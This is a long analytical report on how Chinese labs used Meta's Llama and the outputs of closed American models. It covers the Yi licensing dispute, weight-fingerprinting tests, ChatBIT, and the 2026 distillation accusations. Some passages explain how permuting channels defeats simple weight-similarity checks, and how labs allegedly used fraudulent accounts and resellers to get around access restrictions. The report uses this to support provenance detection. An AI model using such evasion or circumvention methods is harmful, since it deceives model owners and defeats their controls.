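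The wording of the licence supports Hugging Face on the code that people would use to run Yi. The definition covers only what Meta distributes on its own page, and Hugging Face's file is a separate program. According to the notice at the top of the file, EleutherAI and Hugging Face hold the copyright, and the code comes from EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX library, with changes to fit Llama's design. The file has an Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. JosephusCheung's reading would also have the strange result that a team that trained a model from scratch would fall under Meta's licence as soon as its users ran the model with Hugging Face's Llama code.

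Hartford's broader point about architecture is probably right too. American copyright law protects the text of a program but not methods of operation, and anyone could implement Llama's architecture from Meta's paper without accepting the licence. His analogy is weaker, because in 2021 the US Supreme Court found that Google had made fair use of Oracle's programming interface but left open whether copyright protects interfaces at all.

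01.AI said it had renamed the tensors in order to test Llama, which may be the more awkward point for the company, though nobody in the thread raised it. If its engineers ran Llama 2 to learn how to make Yi better, that comes closer to using Llama 2 "to improve" another model than anything Yi's users did later. The licence does not define "improve", and a developer who only measures a competitor's model is hardly improving its own in the sense Meta meant. 01.AI did not publish what it tested. Meta does not appear to have complained, and no court has ruled on the question.

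After 01.AI converted its files, JosephusCheung asked again, in *Ownership of Yi model derivatives*, who owned modified versions of Yi. The reply was that Yi explicitly used Llama's architecture but was not a derivative of Llama. 01.AI later moved Yi to the Apache 2.0 licence, which removed most of what he had objected to.

### The copied code

*Yi vs llama*, an anonymous comparison on Diffchecker, places 01.AI's original program next to Hugging Face's Llama file. Long stretches are identical except for names, such as `YiRMSNorm` in place of `LlamaRMSNorm`. The programmers' comments match too, including a note that the RoPE code departs from the published paper but gives the same result. Two teams working independently from the same equations would write similar formulas but not identical comments.

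01.AI seems to have started from an older version of Hugging Face's file. 01.AI's program contains two complete helper functions that the newer Llama file has reduced to stubs with a warning that they are obsolete. 01.AI also added support for FlashAttention, dropped some options for stretching Llama to longer texts, and raised the number that sets RoPE's rotation speeds from 10,000 to 5 million. With 128 numbers per attention head, the slowest-rotating pair takes about 25 million tokens to complete a turn, up from about 54,000, which helps the model tell distant positions apart.

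The comparison also suggests a licensing problem that the thread overlooked. Hugging Face's copyright notice appears only on the Llama side, and the Apache licence requires anyone who distributes a modified version of the code to keep such notices. If 01.AI dropped the notice without reproducing it elsewhere, it broke Hugging Face's and EleutherAI's licence terms, not Meta's. Neither organisation seems to have minded. Hugging Face's engineer offered 01.AI help, and EleutherAI defended the company.

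01.AI said the vocabulary, training text and training were its own. Outsiders can easily check the vocabulary, which comes with the model and is twice the size of Llama's, but they cannot inspect the training text.

### What the dimensions can settle

Further training changes the values in a model's tensors but normally not their sizes, so if Yi were a retrained Llama, its dimensions should match those of some Llama model available in 2023. The table includes Code Llama, a version of Llama 2 that Meta had trained further on computer code.

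| | Layers | Width | Query heads | Key/value heads | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama and Llama 2, 7B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 32 | 32,000 |
| Llama and Llama 2, 13B | 40 | 5,120 | 40 | 40 | 32,000 |
| Llama, 33B | 60 | 6,656 | 52 | 52 | 32,000 |
| Code Llama, 34B | 48 | 8,192 | 64 | 8 | 32,000 |
| Llama, 65B | 80 | 8,192 | 64 | 64 | 32,000 |
| Llama 2, 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 64 | 8 | 32,000 |
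| **Yi-6B** | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 4 | 64,000 |
| **Yi-34B** | 60 | 7,168 | 56 | 8 | 64,000 |

Yi-34B does not have the same dimensions as any of the Llama models. The first-generation 33B Llama has the same number of layers but is narrower, so 01.AI would have had to enlarge almost every matrix to turn it into Yi-34B. 01.AI did enlarge one of its own trained models in 2024, making Yi-9B by adding layers to Yi-6B and training on another 0.8 trillion tokens. But adding layers is much simpler than widening all of them, and there is no sign that 01.AI tried to widen a Llama model.

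Yi-6B is harder to rule out. It has the same width and the same number of layers and query heads as Llama 7B, and its feed-forward block has the same inner width, 11,008. That number is a small trace of Meta's code, which rounds the result of the usual formula, 8*d*/3, up to the next multiple of 256. For a width of 4,096, the formula gives about 10,923.

Yi-6B differs from Llama 7B in only two dimensions. It has 4 key and value heads instead of 32, and its vocabulary is twice as large. The first change removes 0.94 billion of Llama 7B's 6.74 billion weights and the second adds 0.26 billion, which gives the 6.06 billion weights in Yi-6B's files.

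A developer could have converted Llama into a model with exactly Yi-6B's shape. A published method turns ordinary attention into grouped-query attention by averaging the keys and values of the heads in each group, which here would contain eight heads. The developer would also have needed to add new tables for Yi's larger vocabulary and train the model further. A note in 01.AI's configuration file describes the averaging, but the same note appears in Hugging Face's file for Llama, so it came with the copied code and is not evidence that 01.AI converted Llama.

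### Testing descent from the weights

The values of the weights could settle the matter. Two teams that train the same architecture begin from different random numbers and finish with weights that have almost nothing to do with each other, even if the models behave alike. Fine-tuning makes only small changes to weights that already exist. The simplest test lines up two matching tensors, *a* and *b*, and computes their cosine similarity:

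cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ*a*<sub>i</sub>*b*<sub>i</sub> / (√Σ*a*<sub>i</sub>² √Σ*b*<sub>i</sub>²).

Identical tensors score 1. Unrelated tensors with *n* numbers scattered around zero typically score about 1/√*n* above or below zero by chance. One feed-forward matrix in Yi-6B has 45 million numbers, so a chance score would be around 0.00015 in either direction. Even a score of 0.05 would be very hard to explain without a common ancestor.

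The two tensors that started the dispute would be useless for this test because their values start at 1 and mostly stay positive, so almost any two models would look alike. The query and feed-forward matrices would work well, because someone converting Llama 7B into Yi-6B would not have needed to change their shapes.

A developer who wanted to hide a copy could defeat the simple test. The feed-forward block in Yi-6B has 11,008 inner channels. Shuffling them in the same way in all three matrices leaves the model's answers unchanged but reduces the cosine similarity to nearly zero. Researchers therefore look for fingerprints that survive such rearrangement and, ideally, long further training.

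Some of them compare how models behave internally. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses refusal vectors, the directions in a model's internal activity that separate requests it refuses from requests it answers. Among eight independently trained models with similar architectures and sizes, the average similarity was below 0.01. For Yi, this means that an architecture copied from Llama should not by itself produce a false match. In a second test, the method traced all 76 derivatives to the right one of six base models. Its confidence was highest for compressed copies and lowest for models made by merging others. But every model in that test came from one of the six, so the test did not measure how often the method would wrongly identify an independently trained model as a derivative.

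*Who Built This Model? (2026)* criticizes input-based methods for depending on the choice of prompts. It found that existing approaches often fail to tell lines of descent apart, so it combines several signals from the weights alone into one fingerprint.

Neither Hartford's thread nor EleutherAI's article compares Yi's weights with Llama's, and there seems to be no published test that does. This is odd, since anyone can download Yi-6B and Llama 7B and run a simple comparison on an ordinary computer. Critics in late 2023 had good reason to try it, and a match would have been news, so the lack of a reported match is weak evidence in 01.AI's favour. 01.AI also trained both its models on the same text, and a company that could pretrain Yi-34B had little to gain from borrowing the weights of a model a fifth of the size. Yi-6B's weights were most likely independent of Llama's, but the evidence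 is circumstantial and relies partly on 01.AI's own account.

### Pangu and Qwen

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), a paper by an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI, alleged that Huawei had made its Pangu Pro MoE model from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B by "upcycling". Upcycling turns an ordinary model into a mixture of experts, in which each layer has many feed-forward blocks and uses only a few for each token. The developer copies each layer's trained feed-forward block several times, then trains the model further so that the copies specialise.

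The test behind the allegation measures the spread of values in each attention matrix, layer by layer, and compares the resulting profiles. Shuffling a matrix does not change the spread of its values, and the paper reports that the pattern survives long training. Pangu's profiles had an average correlation of 0.927 with Qwen's, far above what the paper found for typical pairs of models. Huawei's Noah's Ark research lab denied the allegation in July 2025, saying it had not trained Pangu from another company's model and had followed the licences of the open-source code it used.

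A correlation of 0.927 justifies suspicion and a closer look at the weights themselves, but it does not prove copying. The profile for each kind of matrix has one number per layer, and Qwen-2.5 14B has 48 layers, so the comparison uses a few dozen numbers, whereas cosine similarity would use millions. Models trained in similar ways may also show similar trends from the first layer to the last.

If the allegation were true, Huawei would have gained far more from Qwen than 01.AI did from Llama. Alibaba trained the Qwen-2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. Training a model with 14.7 billion weights on that many tokens takes about 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, two and a half times as many as Yi-34B took. A company that started from the finished weights would not have to repeat that training. Yet Huawei might have broken no important licence term, because Alibaba released the model under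 Apache 2.0, which allows this kind of reuse if the developer keeps the required notices. Huawei's offence would have been to present the model as its own work.

### Credit and know-how

01.AI could have avoided most of its trouble by naming Llama when it released Yi. Alibaba had used at least as much of Llama's architecture in Qwen, but it credited Llama in its Qwen report that September and faced no comparable dispute. 01.AI credited Llama in its own Yi report, four months after releasing the model.

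Developers in both countries expect this kind of credit. Peng reported in the South China Morning Post that two Stanford students apologised in 2024 after people noticed that their model, Llama 3-V, resembled one from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. The students admitted that the architectures were "very similar".

01.AI's failure to credit Llama is weak evidence of how much it learned from Meta. The program it copied runs a finished model and is tiny compared with the software needed to train one. It contained no training text and could not have shown 01.AI how to filter the text it collected.

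01.AI's test results also suggest that its data and training set Yi apart from Llama. *Yi* reports that Yi-34B scored 76.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, against 69.7 for Llama 2 70B. On C-Eval, an exam in Chinese, the scores were 81.4 and 50.1. Yi-34B did worse on programming, scoring 32.1 against 38.4, and 01.AI says it deliberately included little code in the training text. These are the company's own comparisons, and test questions can leak into training data. But the two models have nearly the same architecture and Yi is half the size, so the architecture cannot explain why Yi did better in Chinese and worse at programming.

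Llama's format probably helped 01.AI more after training than before it, because people could use existing Llama tools on Yi. EleutherAI points out that the shared format also helped Meta, because developers who ignored Meta's conventions were now at a disadvantage.

Without Llama, 01.AI could have started from GPT-NeoX, the open library that Hugging Face's Llama file came from. The company would have lacked Meta's evidence that this combination of parts works at scale, and it would have had fewer early users. It would still have needed the training text and the chips, which Llama did not supply.

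## Chinese use of released Llama weights

01.AI used Llama's design but probably not its weights. Many smaller Chinese teams did download the weights, because adapting a finished model costs a small fraction of what it costs to pretrain one.

### Teaching Llama Chinese

Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca was one of the first such projects, and its makers documented it unusually well. *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca* (Cui, Yang and Yao, 2023) first described their method that April, weeks after Llama's weights leaked.

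Meta had trained Llama mostly on English. Its 32,000-token vocabulary included fewer than a thousand Chinese characters, and the model's tokenizer split any other Chinese character into three or four tokens, one for each byte used to store it. One 28-character Chinese sentence took 35 tokens.

The team built a Chinese vocabulary of 20,000 tokens and merged it with Llama's, which gave 49,953 tokens after duplicates were removed. They then added 17,953 rows after the existing ones in both Llama's input and output token tables. The same sentence now took 16 tokens, so the model could write Chinese about twice as fast.

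The new rows were useless until the model had learned what to put in them, so the team continued pretraining on Chinese text. It used 20 gigabytes for the basic models and 120 for versions it called "Plus". To save money it used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a matrix of weights and trains a small correction to it. If *W*<sub>0</sub> is the frozen matrix and *x* the input, the output becomes

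*h* = *W*<sub>0</sub>*x* + *BAx*,

where *B* is tall and thin and *A* is short and wide. An attention matrix in Llama 7B has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million weights. With *B* eight columns wide and *A* eight rows high, the correction has only 65,536. Training also needs much less memory, because the program keeps no record of past corrections for the frozen weights.

In the basic 7B model, the LoRA corrections had about 8 million weights, and the two vocabulary tables, which the team trained in full, had 409 million. Together, the corrections and tables made up 6% of the model.

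Cui and colleagues used up to 48 of Nvidia's A40 cards and do not say for how long, but their figures allow an estimate. In the new vocabulary, 120 gigabytes of Chinese is about 23 billion tokens. Training with frozen weights takes roughly four operations per weight per token instead of six, so the 13B model needed

4 × (13 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (23 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations.

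An A40 can do about 150 trillion operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 48 of them would finish in five days. Meta had used about 65 times as much computation to pretrain the original model on a trillion tokens.

Finally, the team fine-tuned the model on between 2 million and 4.3 million pairs of instructions and answers, some of which came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. This turned a model that continues text into one that responds to requests, which the team called Chinese-Alpaca.

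The team tested its models on C-Eval, the Chinese multiple-choice exam, and used the original Llama as a baseline. Guessing scores 25.

| | No worked examples | Five worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 13B | 28.5 | 29.6 |
| With 20 GB of Chinese text | 29.2 | 33.7 |
| With 120 GB of Chinese text | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| With 120 GB and instructions | 41.5 | 39.9 |
| Llama 33B | 32.4 | 36.0 |
| With 20 GB of Chinese text | 34.6 | 39.5 |
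| With 20 GB and instructions | 41.6 | 40.4 |

Training the 13B model on six times as much Chinese text did not change its score. Most of the improvement came from the instructions, and part of it may reflect practice at answering questions rather than new knowledge.

Some abilities seem to have carried over from English. Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to score their models on 200 tasks and checked the scores by hand. The 33B model was trained on only a sixth as much Chinese text as the Plus 13B model, but it scored 84.5 to 61.5 on numerical reasoning and 84.0 to 67.5 on programming. Only the 33B model correctly answered that a kilogram of cotton weighs the same as a kilogram of iron. It was worse at writing letters and articles. The team suggests that the model inherited its reasoning from Llama, since reasoning depends less on language than writing does. Its larger size, which also came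 from the released weights, is another part of the explanation.

### Making data and testing ideas

A laboratory can use a downloaded model without building its own product on it, for example to filter training text. The model predicts each page token by token, and the average error is a rough guide to quality. Very high errors often mean garbled text, and very low ones often mean repetition. A developer can also use the model to grade pages directly, or to write exercises and answers to train another model.

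Meta similarly used Llama 2 to label examples for the programs that selected good text for Llama 3. It is unclear how often Chinese laboratories used Llama this way. Llama 2's licence forbade it in most cases, so laboratories that did it had a reason not to disclose it.

Researchers also use downloaded models to test ideas. If two teams start from the same weights and change one thing, any difference in the results probably comes from that change. Researchers can also inspect the model's internal values as it runs. Users of a paid service cannot do this, and its owner can replace the model at any time.

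### The slide shown to Li Qiang

Xinhua's *Chinese premier stresses deep integration of sci-tech, industrial innovation* (2024) reported that Premier Li Qiang visited the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on 13 March 2024. State television showed part of a presentation he saw there. According to the South China Morning Post, the presentation warned of "a serious lack of self-sufficiency" because most Chinese language models were built on Llama. It also described training models with 100 billion weights as "very unstable" because China had dozens of incompatible domestic chips.

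*Li Qiang inspects Autonomous driving, chips and AI in Beijing* (Bishop, 2024) attributed the slide to the academy. But the South China Morning Post noticed the logo of Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, and the company confirmed that it had attended. If Zhipu wrote the slide, it had a commercial interest in warning about dependence on Llama, because the warning made Zhipu look like the exception. The first paper on its GLM design dates from 2021, two years before Llama. Tang Jie, whose Tsinghua laboratory Zhipu grew out of, kept to the same position in his talk *GLM*, which presents the design as "self-developed".

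As with Yi, "built on Llama" could refer to the weights or only to the architecture. The main laboratories' own reports suggest that they used only the architecture. Alibaba and 01.AI credited Llama's design and described pretraining on their own text. The start-up Baichuan wrote in 2023 that its first model had the same design as Llama and was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's first language-model report, in January 2024, described a model that largely followed Llama's design and was trained from scratch on 2 trillion tokens. If these accounts are accurate, the companies could have learned most of what they took from Llama by reading its paper and code, without downloading the weights.

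The slide's claim may still have been true of most Chinese models. The South China Morning Post reported that more than 200 were on the market, and few of their developers could have afforded to pretrain a model. Many were probably fine-tuned versions of Llama or another open model, but there seems to be no published count.

Later accounts have the same ambiguity. Stanford HAI states that many laboratories first built on Llama "and its architecture", and links to two examples, Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca, which reused the weights, and an article about Yi. In November 2023 Jia Yangqing, a former Alibaba vice president, complained that a major Chinese company's model was Llama with a few variable names changed, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs. His complaint, like Hartford's about Yi, does not establish where the weights came from.

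### ChatBIT

On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had used Llama to make ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions (Pomfret and Pang, 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*). The story drew on a paper by six researchers, two of whom worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body.

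*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes fine-tuning Llama 13B on about 100,000 dialogue records that the researchers collected online. They wanted a model that would invent fewer facts when helping analysts with open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public material. Reuters calls the base model Llama 2 but dates it to February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama. The paper's abstract names LLaMA-13B, which fits that date.

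Almost any university department could have done this. If each record had 1,000 tokens and the team made three passes through the records, the work would take about 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, which a single server with eight A100 chips could do in about seven hours.

Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that American academics made from the same Llama model. They used BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how closely the wording of an answer matches a reference answer. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU and between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on three versions of ROUGE. These are small gains for a model trained on military dialogue and tested on military questions, and an answer can share many words with the reference and still be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, ChatBIT accurately described the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna did not, according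 to Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*.

Reuters also reported that ChatBIT beat some models that were "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4, which makes ChatBIT sound much stronger than it was. Cheung traces the figure to a claim about Vicuna. Vicuna's developers used GPT-4 to grade answers to 80 questions and claimed that their model had 90% of the quality of ChatGPT, an older and weaker system than GPT-4.

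Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. That is true of the records alone, but ChatBIT was built on a Llama model already trained on a trillion tokens. The researchers could use so little data because Meta had already done this expensive initial training.

Other Chinese military researchers used Llama 2. Cheung describes a study from the state aircraft maker AVIC on jamming enemy radar in air combat. Llama chose the general settings, and a second program, trained by trial and error, made quick adjustments. In one simulation, this raised the jamming score by about 25 to 31%. Researchers at the arms manufacturer NORINCO explored using Llama 2 to control simulated forces in exercises. Neither study shows that the military put a system into service, and Reuters could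 not establish whether the military used ChatBIT.

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any PLA use was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". The policy bans military use, but Meta has little power to enforce it against someone who already has the weights.

Meta also said the matter was unimportant. Andy Stone, a spokesman, called the role of a "single and outdated version" of an American model "irrelevant" because, he said, China was investing over a trillion dollars to overtake the United States. The Hill's *Whistleblower tells senators that Meta undermined US security, interests* also quotes him as saying that Chinese companies released open models at least as fast as American ones. Nover pointed out in *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers* that Meta's newest model by then was Llama 3.2.

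How much China invests has no bearing on whether Llama helped the PLA, and an old model can be good enough for sorting documents. Stone's point about Chinese open models is much stronger. In *Artificial Eyes*, a study of Chinese military intelligence for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) judged that the PLA and China's defence industry had very likely used both American models, from Meta and OpenAI, and Chinese ones, from DeepSeek, Tsinghua, Zhipu and Alibaba. The PLA very likely adopted DeepSeek's models rapidly in early 2025. If Meta had never released Llama, ChatBIT's makers could have fine-tuned a Chinese model instead, perhaps with somewhat worse results.

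### Did Llama help DeepSeek?

Sarah Wynn-Williams was a director of public policy at Facebook, now Meta, until 2017, more than five years before the company released Llama. Wynn-Williams (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee on 9 April 2025 that Llama had "contributed significantly to Chinese advances in AI technologies like DeepSeek". Most of the hearing concerned Facebook's efforts to enter the Chinese market. She had internal documents about those efforts but none to offer on DeepSeek. When Senator Josh Hawley asked whether Llama had something to do with DeepSeek, she replied that this had been "widely reported", according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025).

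She went further in her written answers, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2025), stating that DeepSeek's model and Alibaba's Qwen 3 were both "built on" Llama and would have been impossible without it. As her source, she cited a guide from Amazon's cloud business to running "DeepSeek-R1 distilled Llama models".

DeepSeek's Llama-based models are evidence of knowledge moving out of China rather than into it. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also released six smaller models, which it made by fine-tuning four Qwen models and two Llama models on about 800,000 worked examples, most of them produced by R1. The two Llama derivatives, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, started from Meta's weights, but what they learned in fine-tuning came mainly from R1.

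R1 itself came from DeepSeek-V3, a mixture of experts with 671 billion weights, of which it uses about 37 billion for each token. The largest Llama at the time had 405 billion weights and used all of them for every token. Turning a Llama into V3 would have meant rebuilding nearly every layer. DeepSeek reports training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes

6 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations,

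about five times the computation behind Yi-34B. A company that had found a way to start from Meta's weights would have had little reason to spend that much.

R1 is easily confused with DeepSeek's small models, two of which contain Llama's weights. R1 is far too large for an ordinary computer, so many people who say they run DeepSeek at home use one of the small models. Llama did influence DeepSeek, which credited Llama's design in its 2024 report. Qwen 3 also has an architecture close to Llama's, but Alibaba reports pretraining it on 36 trillion tokens.

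Wynn-Williams also drew "a straight line" from briefings that Facebook gave Chinese officials from 2015 onwards to the military use of Llama. ChatBIT's makers could download the model, so they did not need a briefing. Meta's spokesman Ryan Daniels called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims". Roll Call's *Whistleblower* (2025) quotes his statement, which, as quoted, was about whether Meta operated in China and did not mention DeepSeek.

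### What the weights saved

Llama's weights saved small teams a great deal of money. Cui and colleagues built a usable Chinese chatbot with a small fraction of the computation used to train Llama, and ChatBIT's makers needed even less. With only papers and open code, both teams would have had to pay for pretraining.

The saving in time was probably smaller. Tsinghua and Zhipu released ChatGLM-6B, an open Chinese chatbot, in March 2023, the same month that Llama's weights leaked. On the C-Eval leaderboard that June, it scored 38.9, against 41.5 for Chinese-Alpaca-Plus-13B, which was twice its size. GLM-130B had been available since August 2022 and scored 44.0, though it needed a whole server to run. Without Llama, a university that wanted to experiment with a Chinese model would hardly have had to wait, but it would have had fewer sizes to choose from and probably weaker programming and reasoning.

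Companies that wanted a leading model gained much less from the weights, because adapting Llama did not produce one. Cui and colleagues' Chinese-Alpaca-33B scored 41.6 on C-Eval in mid-2023. 01.AI reported a score of 81.4 for Yi-34B, which had almost the same size and architecture. Test conditions may explain some of the difference, but 01.AI had chosen its training text with Chinese in mind from the start, while Cui and colleagues had added a few billion tokens of Chinese to a mostly English model.

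## Training on the outputs of closed American models

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, do not release the weights of their leading models, so Chinese developers cannot download them as they did Llama. But the companies sell access to these models, and a developer that collects enough of their answers can use them to train its own model, a method called distillation.

### What a student model learns

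Engineers call the model that gives the answers the teacher and the model that trains on them the student. The student trains in the usual way, but the text it learns to predict comes from the teacher. If *x* is a question and *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>n</sub> are the tokens of the teacher's answer, the student's error is

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*y*<sub>t</sub> | *x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>t−1</sub>),

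where *p* is the probability the student gave to the token that the teacher actually wrote.

In the form of distillation that Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google described in 2015, a student model learns from the probabilities a teacher model gives to every possible answer. A teacher completing "The capital of Australia is" might give 97% to Canberra and 2% to Sydney, from which the student also learns that Sydney is a more plausible wrong answer than an unrelated word. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can see all these probabilities, but a paid service usually returns only "Canberra", so the student learns less from each answer.

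A student model can learn much more from answers with reasoning steps than from bare answers. If it sees only "408" as the answer to 17 × 24, it may memorise the number. If the teacher model writes that 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408, the student can learn a method that also works for 23 × 31. Writing out the steps also lets a model do more computation on a hard problem, because it does a roughly fixed amount per token.

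In its report on R1, DeepSeek measured how much a model can gain from training on another model's outputs. It trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and learns from whether it got them right. The model then solved 47% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics contest. When DeepSeek instead fine-tuned the same Qwen model on worked solutions from R1, the model solved 72.6%.

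Companies that sell reasoning models often hide the raw reasoning or show only a summary, partly to prevent others from training models on it. A customer can still ask the model to explain how it might have reached an answer. The explanation may not match what the model did, but a student model can learn from any series of steps that leads to the right result.

A developer can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts at a task, then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The student doesn't imitate the teacher's answers in this method. The teacher can write the tasks too, so people don't have to invent tens of thousands of them.

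Training on a closed model's outputs does not give the developer that model's weights, training code or serving infrastructure, and the outputs reveal little about its architecture. The student model must already be capable, so its developer still needs chips, pretraining text and engineers. The student's weights also do not resemble the teacher's. The weight comparisons that could settle whether Yi descended from Llama would therefore not detect that a model was trained on Claude's outputs, even if Anthropic gave investigators Claude's weights.

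### The accusations of early 2026

American companies suspected DeepSeek of distillation before it became famous. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek take large volumes of data from OpenAI's service as early as 2024. DeepSeek later told *Nature*'s reviewers of its R1 paper that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by other AI models.

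In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation and had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. The passages that Just Security quotes do not include the volume of outputs collected. Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

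| | Exchanges | What the company was after | Basis for naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and replacements for politically sensitive questions | Request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of software tools, control of a computer, vision | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

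Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it alleges that the three companies got access through resellers and false accounts.

The evidence is strongest on who sent the requests, because Anthropic has the logs. Anthropic also found that the prompts were repetitive and concentrated on a few valuable skills, unlike normal use. But it generally cannot see what happens to an answer after delivery. The MiniMax case comes closest to showing this, because Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This makes it very likely that MiniMax was collecting training material, but it doesn't show how much MiniMax's model improved as a result.

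The companies making these accusations compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also supports restrictions on chip exports to China, and argued in the same post that people misread rapid Chinese progress as a sign that the restrictions had failed. It therefore had commercial and political reasons to stress distillation. Outsiders cannot check its counts without the logs, although it says other companies saw the same actors on their services.

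The US government made the same accusation in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had sent federal agencies a memo about "industrial-scale campaigns" by mostly China-based actors. The memo acknowledged that the copies could not match the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. The Chinese embassy called the allegations "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. A State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.

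Anthropic's largest figures concern Alibaba. In June it said operators affiliated with Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. In September it reported more than 151 million exchanges for May to July, peaking at nearly 3 million a day, according to ThePrint. The two periods overlap, so the figures should not be added together. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on its replies. If so, those customers may have sent sensitive information to an American company without knowing.

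### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. With 2.8 trillion weights, it was one of the largest models a Chinese company had released. It was also the first open-weight model to lead a well-known ranking of how well models build web pages. People soon said that Moonshot had distilled it from someone else's model.

Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied this on 21 July. 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* ("Kimi K3 takes off, Moonshot answers the controversy"), quoted him crediting K3's improvement to original changes in its architecture. He named a training method that he said got as much from 20 trillion tokens as others got from 40 trillion, a form of attention that needs less compute for long texts, and a new way of passing information between layers. Moonshot said the architectural changes made K3 scale about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2.

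These are credible as Moonshot's own work, since nobody can get an attention mechanism by asking Claude questions. But Huang was answering the claim that K3 was copied from an existing model, and a company can invent its own architecture and still use Claude's answers in the last stages of training.

The next day Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model, through large-scale covert distillation. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported that he presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the alleged copying "a heist".

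Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so his company must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS". He was counting from Fable's return to service. Anthropic had first launched it on 9 June, then withdrawn it for almost three weeks because of US export controls. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, also quoted AI experts who called the charge "political" and "reckless".

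Two weeks is far too short to pretrain K3 but long enough to fine-tune it. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, so perhaps 60 billion of its weights are active at a time. Suppose Moonshot had collected as many examples as DeepSeek used to make its small R1 models, 800,000, with 5,000 tokens in each. Training on them would take

6 × (60 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (4 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations,

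or under two hours on 2,048 A100 chips running at 40% of their maximum speed. Pretraining on 20 trillion tokens would keep the same chips busy for most of a year.

Moonshot would also have had to collect the answers, filter them and test the result in the few weeks when Fable was available, so Fable could have supplied at most a late addition to K3. Anthropic wrote in its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), that one distillation case had involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. That makes Kratsios's charge more plausible but does not show that the answers were used to train K3. Older Claude models are a more likely source of help, since by February Anthropic had already accused Moonshot of collecting millions of their answers.

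Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, claimed that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the text a model generates, and another model trained on that text can inherit it. This could be much better evidence than account logs because it would come from the finished Chinese model. Anyone can download K3, so outside researchers could repeat the test if the government published its method. They would need to rule out accidental copying, since the web contains a lot of text written by American models.

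### The September advisory and the House report

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and the Shanghai start-up StepFun. MeriTalk reported that the agencies accused the companies of extracting billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024.

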